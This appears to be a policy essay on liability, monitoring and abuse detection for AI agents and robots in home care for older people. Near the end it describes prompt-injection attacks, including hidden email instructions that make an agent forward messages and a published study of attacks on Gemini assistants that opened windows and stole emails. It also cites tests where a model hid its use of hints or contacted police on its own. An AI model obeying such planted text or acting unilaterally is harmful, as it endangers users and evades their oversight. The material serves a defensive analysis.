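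Lord Hughes dissented. He thought the foster parents were more like carefully selected independent contractors. Canada's Supreme Court had also refused to impose liability in a similar case in 2003, partly because a government can't control foster homes closely enough for liability to prevent abuse. Lord Reed replied that vicarious liability has never required close control. Before modern communications, a shipowner could be liable for what the master of a ship did far out at sea, even though the owner couldn't know about it at the time. A developer who can't predict everything its agent will do in someone's kitchen is in much the same position.

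### Two attacks in American homes

American courts are often reluctant to hold employers vicariously liable for employees' deliberate crimes, so victims tend to argue negligence instead. Thomas and Teresa Keith, an elderly couple in poor health, hired an aide through Health-Pro, a home-care company in North Carolina. They told the company that money had gone missing twice. Health-Pro suspected the aide, who had a criminal record, but kept sending her. In September 2016 she organised an armed robbery of the couple's home.

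A jury awarded the Keiths $750,000. An appeals court overturned the verdict, partly because the aide wasn't at work during the robbery, but the Supreme Court of North Carolina disagreed. It held that employers are "in no way general insurers" of what their staff do, but that this company had left a suspected thief in a position to harm vulnerable clients. A robot company that received two reports of a machine dropping people and left it switched on would be open to a similar argument.

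In December 2019, Roy Holden, a technician for the cable company Charter, made a service call at the home of 83-year-old Betty Thomas. He came back the next day, off duty but in a company van, stabbed her to death and stole her credit cards. According to Telecompetitor's *Charter Stabbing Death Award*, a jury found Charter grossly negligent for hiring him without looking into his employment history. An earlier employer had fired him for forgery, falsifying documents and harassing a colleague.

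The jury awarded more than $7 billion, which the judge cut to about $1.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Texas judge rules Charter Spectrum must pay $1.1 billion*. Charter appealed, and the two sides settled for an undisclosed sum. Keys (2023), in *Charter reduces financial award in lawsuit over murdered customer*, reports that Charter's liability insurance would cover the whole settlement. The billions in the headlines are therefore a poor measure of what the killing cost the company, although its insurance premiums may have gone up later.

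### Platforms that only introduce carers

A company can avoid most of this responsibility by not supplying carers. Care.com's *Terms of Use* (2022) for the United Kingdom describes the company as an online venue where families and carers find each other. The company tells families it doesn't generally check references or whether carers have valid criminal-record checks. Families agree not to hold Care.com liable for anything a carer does, as far as the law allows, and the company advises them to make sure their own insurance covers carers working in their home.

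Elder, a British introductory agency, takes a similar position on medicines. It can suggest that its self-employed carers get training, but it tells customers that it has no oversight or control of this part of their care. CQC's *Personal care* explains that, in England, an agency that introduces carers needn't register if it has no "ongoing role" in directing the care.

There is a fair case for such platforms, because they act as noticeboards rather than employers and may give families cheaper care and more choice. But under the rule, a platform that trained its carers and followed up complaints would look more like an employer, and so might, perversely, take on more liability than one that did neither.

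An app store that lists household assistants could reasonably say that it only connects users with providers. But a company that updates a robot every month, runs its model on company servers and supplies its remote operators clearly has an ongoing role, regardless of its contract terms.

### How the threat of paying can prevent harm

Suppose a company can spend $5,000 a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million injury from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents $10,000 of harm a year on average, so it is worth buying. Whether the company buys it depends on how much of that harm it expects to pay for.

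| Company | Average payment per injury | Yearly saving from the precaution | Buys it for $5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, and victims always trace the harm to it | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Has only $300,000 in assets | $300,000 | $3,000 | No |
| Rich, but victims trace only 40% of harms to it | $400,000 | $4,000 | No |
| Has $300,000, and victims trace 40% | $120,000 | $1,200 | No |

In a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem", the economist Steven Shavell analysed companies like the one with $300,000. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court awards. It can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to avoid harm beyond that amount.

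The table assumes that the company pays whether or not it was careful, as under vicarious liability. Shavell showed that negligence law can work better on companies with few assets. Under negligence, a company that buys the precaution owes nothing, so it avoids the whole 2% risk of having to pay. Avoiding that risk is worth $6,000 a year to the company with $300,000, so it would buy the precaution. But this works only if a court can tell that the company should have taken the precaution. A judge can easily see that an agency skipped a background check, but would find it much harder to see that a developer should have trained a model on more examples of frightened people.

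Compulsory insurance is another remedy. If the small company had to carry $1 million of cover, an insurer would need to charge about $20,000 a year without the precaution and $10,000 with it, before costs and profit. The precaution would then pay for itself, provided the insurer could check that the company had taken it. Insurance doesn't solve the tracing problem, because if victims trace only 40% of harms, the premium saving falls to $4,000 and the company still won't buy the precaution.

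Defendants who can't pay are a problem in care. In 1998 a Boston jury awarded $26.5 million to the family of a 32-year-old man who was killed while receiving home care, after two agencies failed to run a criminal check on an employee. One agency went bankrupt, and the other was a charity whose liability the law capped at $20,000, according to *Two home care agencies found negligent* (1998). In Florida, a jury awarded more than $1 billion against two nursing-home companies that had stopped defending the case. Horvitz & Levy (2013) noted that plaintiffs were still trying to collect a 2010 verdict of $114 million against the same companies.

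There is little evidence that lawsuits improve care. David Stevenson, Matthew Spittal and David Studdert linked thousands of negligence claims to quality records for about 1,500 American nursing homes. They reported in 2013 that quality didn't improve after a home was sued and may have slipped slightly. This may be because homes had little to gain from being better. An earlier study by Studdert and colleagues found that the best homes were sued only slightly less often than the worst.

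These studies measure the effect of being sued. Every home in the data knew it could be sued, so the studies don't measure the effect of that threat, and homes might be worse without it. But Lord Reed was right to call it "empirically untested" whether liability would make councils vet and supervise foster parents better. Compensation is a stronger reason than prevention to hold care companies liable, though liability may plausibly prevent some harm too.

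### Who pays when the worker is a machine

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because the law doesn't treat it as a person, and it has no money or liberty to lose. Vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for a wrong its worker committed, doesn't fit AI agents well either. In *Armes*, Lord Reed pointed out that a council can be vicariously liable for a foster parent's negligence only if the foster parent was negligent. Software has no legal duty to be careful, so it commits no wrong for which a company could be vicariously liable.

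A care company could therefore escape vicarious liability by replacing an aide with a robot, even though the woman would be just as helpless. McLachlin's reasons also apply to the robot, because the company put it there, earns money from it and is best placed to make it safer. A legislature could close the gap by making the company pay for harm the robot causes whenever it would have had to pay if a human employee had done the same thing.

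Without such a law, responsibility has to fall on people and companies under other rules:

| Who | What they control | Most likely basis for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training and model updates | Defective product, or negligence |
| Maker or seller of the robot or assistant | Body, instructions and permitted tasks | Defective product, negligence or breach of contract |
| Employer of the remote operator | The operator's work during a session | Ordinary vicarious liability |
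| Household | Where and how the family uses the agent | Negligence, mainly towards visitors |

Liability is easiest to assign when a remote operator is in control, because the operator is a human worker. If an operator carelessly causes a resident to fall, the operator's employer should be liable, just as an agency would be for a careless aide. If software was in control, it would be much harder to determine what went wrong and whether it counts as a defect. The family may not know which was in control until the company discloses its logs.

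### Europe's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the maker of a defective product must pay for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, even if it took every reasonable care. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, which is one day earlier than in the original wording.

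Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking account of the needs of its intended users. A robot that its maker sells to frail people must therefore be safe for people who are unsteady and may grab hold of it. According to the directive's preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

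The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand. The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose this evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If the technology is too complex for her to prove her case fully, she may need to show only that a defect probably existed or probably caused the harm. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

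Makers stay responsible for software they control after the sale, including updates. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that products sold before the new directive applies stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. For example, a robot sold in November 2026 to fetch blankets would probably come under the new directive if an update in 2027 enabled it to help people stand.

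The maker can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. AI companies may try this defence because people understand so little about why models act as they do. But a court could reasonably decide that knowing a model is unpredictable counts as having discovered the defect.

Under EU product liability law, a person injured by a product whose maker is outside the EU can claim from the importer or the maker's European representative. The law does not cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy, the two harms a bill-paying assistant is most likely to cause. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

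### California and Congress

The California Legislature has taken a much smaller step with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Under this law, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The bill is narrow. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly to blame. A family must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for its claim. In a letter supporting the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) argued that it only clarified what even the bill's opponents agreed should be the law. The bill also covers people who use AI, so if the woman's robot knocked over her aide, neither the household nor the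 robot's maker could use the robot's autonomy as a defense.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, which suggests that judges are becoming more willing to accept such claims.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for harm caused by AI. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. Neither bill appears to have passed, and both will lapse if not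 enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Insurance exclusions and small print

Some insurers do not want to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from general business liability policies. A small robot company with such a clause in its policy could discover only after an accident that it is not covered.

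Other insurers have begun to cover AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI systems that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard. This combination is promising because an insurer can reward a precaution only if it can check it. But insurers have hardly any claims from household robots to base prices on, so early premiums will be partly guesswork.

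These policies are for businesses. An ordinary American homeowner's policy typically covers injuries to visitors but not to the people who live in the house, so it would help the aide more than the woman. Bonds also need new wording, because a bond that pays only after a conviction will never cover money taken by an AI agent, which can't be convicted.

User terms can limit a claim in advance. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the past year. They also sent most American disputes to arbitration, where an arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper, but it usually happens in private, so other families don't learn about the fault.

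A daughter who taps "accept" while setting up a robot for her mother may unknowingly agree to arbitration and give up her mother's right to a trial. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), a daughter with a power of attorney had signed an arbitration agreement when her mother entered a nursing home. Kentucky's highest court refused to enforce it because the power of attorney didn't specifically allow her to give up a jury trial. The US Supreme Court rejected that rule because it treated arbitration agreements worse than other contracts.

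Companies can care a great deal about clauses that require arbitration or limit damages. Law & Crime's *Texas Judge Reduces Multi-Billion Dollar Verdict* reports that jurors in the Charter case found the company had forged a service agreement to force the family into arbitration. The family's lawyers said the agreement would have limited damages to less than $200. Europe's new directive forbids makers from using contracts to limit their product liability toward injured people, and American states could copy that rule for injuries in the home.

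### A wrong payment and a fall

Suppose the woman's family ignored the advice to let her bank limit the assistant, and the assistant pays $4,000 to a swindler who sent a forged bill. The European directive doesn't cover this loss because it is purely financial. US federal law limits a customer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. But if a customer gives someone access to her account, that person's payments generally count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop them. Courts haven't settled how this rule applies to software, and the bank will probably argue that the woman authorised the assistant.

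The family could sue the assistant's seller for negligence or breach of contract. It would have to overcome the liability limit in the user terms, and few lawyers would take a $4,000 case, though a small-claims court might hear it. Many families will give up, so the seller is in the same position as the rich company whose victims trace only 40% of harms to it.

A refund promise would work better than a lawsuit. The seller would repay any wrong payment within a few days, up to a fixed limit and regardless of fault, and then try to recover the money. If one payment in 10,000 went wrong and the average loss was $300, refunds would cost the seller an average of three cents per payment. If a seller refused to offer the promise at that price, families would have reason to suspect that its error rate was higher.

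Suppose the robot lets go while helping the woman out of her chair, and she breaks her hip. Human carers face large claims for falls. Diana Dawson, a 74-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, fell off her bed while in the care of an aide from the agency Bayada, and died 29 days later. The aide denied seeing the fall, which Dawson's family said was a lie. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly jury hits home-care agency with $14 million verdict* (2025) reports that a jury awarded her children $14 million.

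| | $4,000 sent to a swindler | Broken hip during a robot-assisted stand |
|---|---|---|
| New EU directive | Doesn't apply | Applies, with disclosure of evidence and easier proof |
| American law | Uncertain claim against the bank or seller | Claim for negligence or a defective product under state law |
| Likely defence | The customer authorised the assistant | The woman grabbed the robot, or the family misused it |
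| Main obstacle | The claim is too small to pursue | Expert evidence is costly, and the maker may be unable to pay |
| Better arrangement | Automatic refund | Compulsory insurance |

In Europe, a woman hurt when a robot let go of her as she was standing up would have a strong claim, because the robot probably malfunctioned in an obvious way. A warning against using the robot for lifting people might not protect the maker, because makers must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a family that sees a robot lift boxes may well let it steady someone getting up. In California, the maker couldn't use the robot's autonomy as a defense, but the family would still need experts to show what was wrong with the robot.

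None of this will pay for her care if the maker is a startup that has run out of money. Most places require drivers to have insurance, and makers should have to show that they have it too before selling a robot that lifts people. After the Philadelphia verdict, $1 million of cover looks low. The policy should also stay in force for as long as the robot is in use, because the company that sold it may close long before the robot wears out.

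## Detecting abuse and error after entry

An insurer can settle a claim for a broken hip because the injury is obvious, but much of the harm in homes is harder to detect. Someone has to notice a bruise or a missing $200, work out the cause and tell a person who can act. With human carers, this usually doesn't happen. An AI agent can leave a far fuller record of its work than an aide can. Whether the record makes a person with dementia safer depends on who reads it, since that person probably can't and the agent's maker may not want to.

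### How common abuse is, and who commits it

*National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study* (Qu, Kaspiew and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 7,000 Australians aged 65 and over who lived in the community. About 15% reported abuse in the previous year, most of it psychological. Around 3% reported neglect, 2% physical abuse and 2% financial abuse. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises American doctors, gives a figure of 11% for people aged 60 and over in *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025). Surveys define abuse differently, so the gap between the countries may not reflect a real difference in abuse rates.

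Disabled people are at greater risk of violence. USPSTF cites a survey of people living outside institutions that found about 46 violent crimes per 1,000 disabled people, compared with 12 per 1,000 people without disabilities. The rate for adults with cognitive disabilities was 83 per 1,000.

Relatives commit more of the abuse of older people than paid carers do. The final report on the Australian survey, the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study*, gives these shares of all the abusers whom victims identified:

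| Abuser | All abuse | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Sons and daughters | 18% | 24–25% |
| Partners | 10% | 24–25% |
| Service providers | 6% | 13% |
| Professional carers | 3% | 14% |

Nearly everyone has relatives or friends, but few of the people in this survey can have had a professional carer, so the 3% doesn't show that professional carers are safer than relatives. The survey also left out people with cognitive impairment and reached too few people who need a lot of care. Professional carers account for a much larger share of neglect cases, where the victim is more likely to depend on someone for care.

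American figures don't separate out paid carers. The Administration for Community Living's *2023 Adult Maltreatment Report* found that 23% of identified abusers were the victim's children and 36% were not relatives, but that 36% includes friends, neighbours and swindlers as well as aides. Of the 37 care providers interviewed for *Responding to Older Adult Maltreatment*, 26 named relatives as common abusers, but 17 had seen another care provider mistreat someone.

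*Research on Abuse in Home Care* (Balkaran, Linton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 46 studies of paid home care and found only limited evidence about abuse of clients. So nobody can give a family a reliable figure for the chance that an aide will abuse a relative, or prove by comparison that a robot is safer.

### Why most abuse never comes to light

The best estimate of unreported abuse is old, dating from 2011. *Under the Radar*, by Lifespan of Greater Rochester, Weill Cornell Medical Center and the New York City Department for the Aging, compared cases recorded by 292 agencies with interviews of 4,156 older New Yorkers or people answering for them.

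| Type of abuse | Interviews, per 1,000 people a year | Agency records, per 1,000 people a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 16.4 | 1.37 | 12 |
| Financial | 42.1 | 0.96 | 44 |
| Neglect | 18.3 | 0.32 | 57 |
| All types | 76.0 | 3.24 | 23.5 |

By these figures, about 96% of abuse never reached an agency that could help. The true share may be lower, since some agencies couldn't retrieve all their cases. It may also be higher, because people whom an abuser controls closely are unlikely to talk freely on the phone.

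Abuse and error in a private home usually have no witness. Green and Ayalon (2018), in *Violations of workers' rights and exposure to work-related abuse*, describe home care workers in Israel as isolated and lightly supervised, which exposes the workers to abuse as well as the people they care for.

Victims who depend on their abuser may also keep quiet for fear of losing care. In 29News' *Warning signs of elder abuse and how to report it* (2026), the ageing expert Amy O'Rourke therefore advises relatives to arrange another carer before reporting. A survey of nearly 700 service providers, described in YourLifeChoices' *About one in six older Australians experiences elder abuse*, found that older people also fear what will happen to the abuser, who is often their child. In the survey by Qu and colleagues, 61% of victims sought no help. About half confronted the abuser, and four in ten broke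 off or avoided contact.

Even if the woman with dementia remembers that an aide slapped her, her daughter may assume she is confused.

Harm can also look like illness, because older people lose weight, become withdrawn and bruise easily for ordinary medical reasons. In 2005 Laura Mosqueda and colleagues reported that nearly 90% of accidental bruises in a group of about 100 older people were on the arms and legs, and that colour was a poor guide to a bruise's age. A bruise on the neck is therefore more suspicious than one on the forearm, but a forearm bruise may still be a sign of abuse, because a rough aide is likely to grab someone there.

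### Screening questions and duties to report

In June 2025 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether doctors do more good than harm by asking every older patient about abuse. It found two studies of questionnaires for older people. One questionnaire, for emergency departments, identified 94% of abused patients and wrongly flagged 16% of those who had not been abused. The other, tested on dental patients, identified 46% and wrongly flagged 27%.

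If 110 of 1,000 patients had suffered abuse, the emergency questionnaire would find 103 of them and wrongly flag 142 other people. The dental questionnaire would find 51 and wrongly flag 240. USPSTF found no studies of whether screening older people leads to less abuse. It warns that an abuser might retaliate or abandon the victim, but it doesn't advise doctors against asking about abuse. If the woman's doctor asks, the aide or relative who drove her to the appointment shouldn't be in the room.

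Most American states require at least some people to report suspected elder abuse, and a few, including Texas and Florida, require it of everyone. Reports generally go to adult protective services, the state or local agencies that investigate abuse of older and disabled adults. These agencies received about 1.5 million reports in 2023 and accepted 885,267, according to the Administration for Community Living. Reports from outsiders matter because victims rarely report abuse themselves. Professionals were a source for 267,347 investigations, and the adults at risk for only 21,688.

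A report of abuse often doesn't establish whether the abuse happened. Investigators confirmed 21% of allegations of physical abuse and 15% of allegations of financial exploitation. Some of the rest were surely false, but investigators may also have failed to confirm true ones, especially where the only witness had dementia. The median investigation took 36 days, which is a long time for someone to keep being washed by an aide under suspicion. State agencies have until May 2028 to comply with a federal rule for their work, the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Protective Services Functions and Grants Programs*.

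England faces similar pressures. *Safeguarding adults, England, 2024 to 2025* counts 640,240 reported concerns and 185,270 formal enquiries. Just over half of the completed enquiries involved a risk in the person's own home, and neglect was the most common risk. Hutchings (2026), in *Cause for alarm*, reports that only 46% of surveyed directors of adult social services were fully confident of meeting their safeguarding duties that year.

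### Visits, bank alerts and electronic clocks

Few safeguards apply after a worker starts. In its 2006 study of nursing homes, The Lewin Group found that states and employers put far more effort into checking workers before hiring them than into monitoring them afterwards. Alerts about new arrests help only after the police have acted.

Supervisors can visit the home to check on an aide's work. Medicare generally requires a nurse or therapist to do this every 14 days for patients who receive skilled care at home, but the aide needn't be there. An unannounced visit during the aide's shift should reveal more, such as whether the client has been given lunch, though an aide can be gentle while a supervisor is watching. Unannounced visits are a sensible idea, but nobody seems to have tested them properly. Balkaran and colleagues found no studies of any measure to protect home care clients from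 abuse.

The evidence from banks is better. AARP, an American organisation for older people, offers bank staff a course on spotting financial exploitation. In a 2019 Virginia Tech evaluation, staff who had taken the course saved customers about 16 times as much money as staff who hadn't, though a few large cases could account for much of that difference. The same year, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that fewer than a third of financial firms' suspicious-activity reports about older customers mentioned telling adult protective services or the police. A bank may therefore notice a theft without alerting anyone who could visit the customer.

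Electronic visit verification systems log home care visits, usually through a phone app. US federal law requires states to use them for home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The systems must record the type of service, the client, the aide, the date, the place, and the start and finish times. They can expose an aide who never turned up, which is a form of neglect, but they can't show whether an aide who was there for an hour washed the client.

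Workers and clients give up some privacy for this limited record. Many of these apps use the phone's location, so they can also show where a disabled person went with her aide. In a 2021 report for the research institute Data & Society, Alexandra Mateescu described workers who lost time or pay because of the system's errors, and clients who felt it confined them to their homes.

### Cameras

New Jersey has lent small hidden cameras to families who suspect a carer of abuse, so they can check without accusing anyone. But no published study seems to have measured whether such cameras reduce abuse in private homes. Convictions based on hidden footage show that cameras can catch an abuser, but not how many abusers moved out of view or how many families spent months watching carers who did nothing wrong.

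The woman loses some of her own privacy in exchange for this protection. A camera may be most useful in the bathroom, where a frail person is alone with an aide, undressed and at risk of falling. A recording of her there could cause serious harm if it leaked. The aide loses privacy too, and the earlier conditions for recording her still apply, so that she doesn't have to consent to keep her job.

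A home robot with cameras raises privacy concerns in every room it enters. *Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 American adults about a robot that could recognise faces and voices. The participants wanted physical privacy controls and clear signs of when it was collecting data. They also expected American health privacy law to cover a robot with a medical use, but it currently doesn't. Their average age was 46, so frail people in their eighties may have different worries.

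### What an action log must hold

An AI agent's software records what the agent does in an action log. People should be able to use the log to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. For example, a daughter who finds a bruise on her mother's left wrist on Sunday may want to know whether the robot caused it when it helped her mother stand on Friday.

| The log should hold | Friday's entry | What it would help settle |
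|---|---|---|
| The command | The mother said "help me up" at 10:02 | Whether she wanted help |
| Sensor data | Video and grip force for 30 seconds before and after | Whether the grip could have caused the bruise |
| The action | Held her left wrist for six seconds | Whether the robot touched the right place |
| The version | A software update the day before | Whether the update changed the grip |
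| Any remote operator | Operator 218 took control at 10:01 | Whether a person was moving the arm |
| Protection from alteration | A digital seal on the entry | Whether anyone changed it after the complaint |

For the bill-paying assistant, the log should keep the bill it read, the payment it requested and the bank's reply. The agent's own explanation may be useful, but it can't reliably replace these records. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its explanation mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose this more often, but an investigator still needs the bill to check the agent's explanation.

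One way to protect a log is to give each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone changes Friday's entry, its code and every later code stop matching. The robot's maker could recalculate all the codes, so it should send the newest one each night to an outside organisation, which could then detect a change without seeing anything private. But this method can't correct an entry that was false from the start or recover something the robot never sensed.

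A log that kept everything forever would itself be dangerous. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend processing data on the device and storing summaries instead of raw recordings. Summaries alone wouldn't explain the bruise, so the robot could keep the raw data from around each physical contact for a month. That would give a daughter who visits every week time to notice a problem. Payment records are less intrusive and should be kept for years, because a family may take that long to discover small, repeated thefts.

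### Who should read the log

The maker often holds the log and has the most to lose if it shows a fault. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has entitled users of connected products to the data those products generate, and products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must make that data easy to access. The right doesn't clearly cover everything an investigator would want, such as conclusions the maker's software drew from the raw data. American families have no equally broad federal right.

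Even with full access, the woman couldn't use a file of thousands of entries. Her monthly paper list of payments could also show when the robot brought her tablets. Who checks the rest of the entries matters a great deal.

| Who checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, but the record stays on the device | Private details don't leave the house | A fire, a theft or the maker's repair technician could destroy it |
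| The daughter | She knows what is normal for her mother | She has little time, and may be the abuser |
| An automated monitor | It can check every action at once | It raises false alarms and may miss what the agent missed |
| An independent body | It has no product to defend | Somebody has to create it and pay for it |

The daughter is the obvious person to read the log, but sons and daughters were 33% of the people who committed financial abuse in the Australian survey. *Family caregiver mistreatment of the elderly*, a study of Spanish family carers, found that a third were at high risk of mistreating the person they looked after, though it measured risk rather than abuse. If only the daughter can read the log, she can steal by telling the assistant to make a payment, and no one else will see the record. A second person, perhaps a brother or the family's accountant, should also receive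 the payment summary, and the log should record who opens it.

An independent body could be modest. It might hold the nightly codes, keep a sealed copy of records after an alarm, and employ a few people to examine serious complaints. It wouldn't need a live view inside anyone's home. The best arrangement is probably to keep most data in the home, use a monitor to detect trouble, and send serious cases to people who work for neither the maker nor the family.

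### A hundred false alarms

A monitor can sound extremely accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one in 100,000 of an agent's actions is harmful. The monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In two million actions:

| | Actions | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 19 |
| Harmless | 1,999,980 | About 2,000 |

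The monitor raises about 105 false alarms for each true one. The emergency department questionnaire wrongly flags people 160 times as often as the monitor wrongly flags actions, yet it raises only about 1.4 false alarms for each true one, because abuse of older people is much more common than harmful actions by this agent. If the agent were safer, an even larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false.

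If the woman's robot and assistant took 1,000 actions a day between them, the daughter would get about one false alarm a day and a true alarm about every 15 weeks. After a month, she might well stop checking them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose counting false alarms per day when judging systems like this, and they warn that people may switch off a system that demands too much attention.

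A second monitor could help. If it examined only the flagged actions, caught 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about 18 true alarms and 20 false ones would reach the daughter. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but monitors built on the same model may both mistake a firm, helpful grip for a rough one.

The response should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Holding a suspicious payment for a few hours usually does little damage, so a payment monitor can be cautious. Stopping a robot halfway through helping the woman stand could make her fall. The safer response is to finish lowering her into the chair and then raise the alarm.

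### Which incidents makers must report now

No law seems to require makers to report every harm an AI agent causes in a home, though older product safety and privacy laws cover the most serious harms.

| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The robot breaks her hip | The maker must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of having information that points to a serious hazard | The maker must report a serious accident through the EU's product safety system |
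| The robot grips her roughly | Usually no duty | Usually no duty |
| The assistant pays $300 to the wrong company | No general duty | No general duty |
| A stranger obtains video of her | State law may require the company to notify her | The company must normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours |

If American regulators class the robot as a medical device, its maker must also report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, generally within 30 days. It is still unclear whether the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers any home robot. California requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but that law is aimed at catastrophes and won't cover minor injuries such as a bruised wrist.

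Companies that employ human carers face a stricter rule in England, where a registered home care agency must tell the Care Quality Commission about any allegation that someone abused a client, even if the client was not injured. A company that only sells robots normally isn't registered, so it has no such duty. A legislature could require any company whose robot touches people as part of their care to report complaints of rough handling. Lawsuits are unlikely to reveal these cases, because few people sue over rough handling that leaves no lasting injury.

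### If the robot sees the aide strike the woman

The robot is bringing a blanket when its camera records the aide hitting the woman in the face. Existing reporting duties apply to people, so the robot has none. A remote operator who saw the blow might have a duty in a state where everyone must report abuse, though it could be unclear which state's law applies if the operator works elsewhere.

There are good reasons to require the robot to report. The woman may be unable or afraid to report the blow herself, and human colleagues can't be relied on to report it either. According to *Personal and Work-Related Factors Associated with Good Care for Institutionalized Older Adults*, staff in institutions may keep quiet about abuse for fear of reprisals, whereas a robot has no job to lose. A recording could also protect an innocent aide by showing that the woman struck first and the aide was only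 blocking her arm. Balkaran and colleagues cite an Israeli study in which workers who supported people with dementia reported work-related abuse much more often than other workers.

The main argument against an automatic report is that a camera can be wrong. An aide who lunges to stop a fall can look violent. Suppose an aide strikes a client in one of every 10,000 visits, and a robot recognises 95% of these blows but also reports a blow in 0.1% of the visits where none occurred. In a million visits, it would correctly report 95 aides and wrongly report about 1,000, many of whom could lose shifts while they were investigated.

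Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model, after being instructed to act boldly, contacted the media or the police about apparent wrongdoing. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. A robot that entered a room one second after a woman began to fall would have incomplete information, because it would not have seen how the fall began.

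A duty to report could also have side effects. An abusive aide might learn to hit the woman in the bathroom, where the family has told the robot not to go. Some families might refuse a robot whose reports could lead to an investigation, and an abuser who controls the household would have the strongest reason to refuse. If the aide leaves on the afternoon of a report and nobody replaces her, the woman may spend the night in her chair.

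These objections count against letting the robot accuse someone by itself, but they are weaker against requiring the company to report suspected abuse. After a suspected blow, the robot could save the recording and send a short clip to a trained reviewer at an independent body. If the reviewer thought abuse was reasonably likely, the company would have to notify adult protective services within a day and help arrange another aide. If the woman was unconscious or the attack was continuing, the robot should call emergency services at once. The household and the aide should know all this before the robot arrives.

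The reviewer shouldn't just send the clip to the account holder, because in another home the person in the video could be the daughter. Someone should also speak to the woman alone and ask what she wants. If she is able to make the decision, she may refuse the agency's help, though some states would still require the report.

The same rule should apply when the robot hurts the woman. If a company reported every suspicious movement by human aides but treated its own robot's rough grip as a private engineering matter, its records would soon make aides look dangerous and robots look safe.

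## Risks that human carers do not bring

The safeguards for home care are designed for a worker who controls her own actions, whose employer can't see what she sees, and who can be in only one house at a time. None of these assumptions holds for AI agents. An outsider may be able to steer an agent, its maker may be able to watch the home through it, and the same fault can appear in thousands of homes at once. An agent can also misjudge its situation in ways that would be very strange in a person.

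### Takeover by outsiders

Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in material an AI agent reads, to get the agent to follow them. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden request to forward a month of messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked. Fortune (2025) warns that a similar attack could drain someone's bank account.

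An AI agent receives instructions from a client's daughter and the contents of a gas bill as text, and has to work out which to obey. If the bill contained a line telling the reader to post the house keys to a stranger, the agent might do it. A human aide would ignore that line, although swindlers fool human aides too.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts and homes to demonstrate 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. Each attack began with an email, calendar invitation or shared document and took effect when the user asked about something ordinary, such as the day's meetings. The attacks opened windows, turned on a boiler, switched off lights, filmed the user through a video call and stole emails. The researchers rated the open window as more serious than the boiler because a burglar could climb in, but for an 84-year-old woman in January,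 the cold might be the greater danger.

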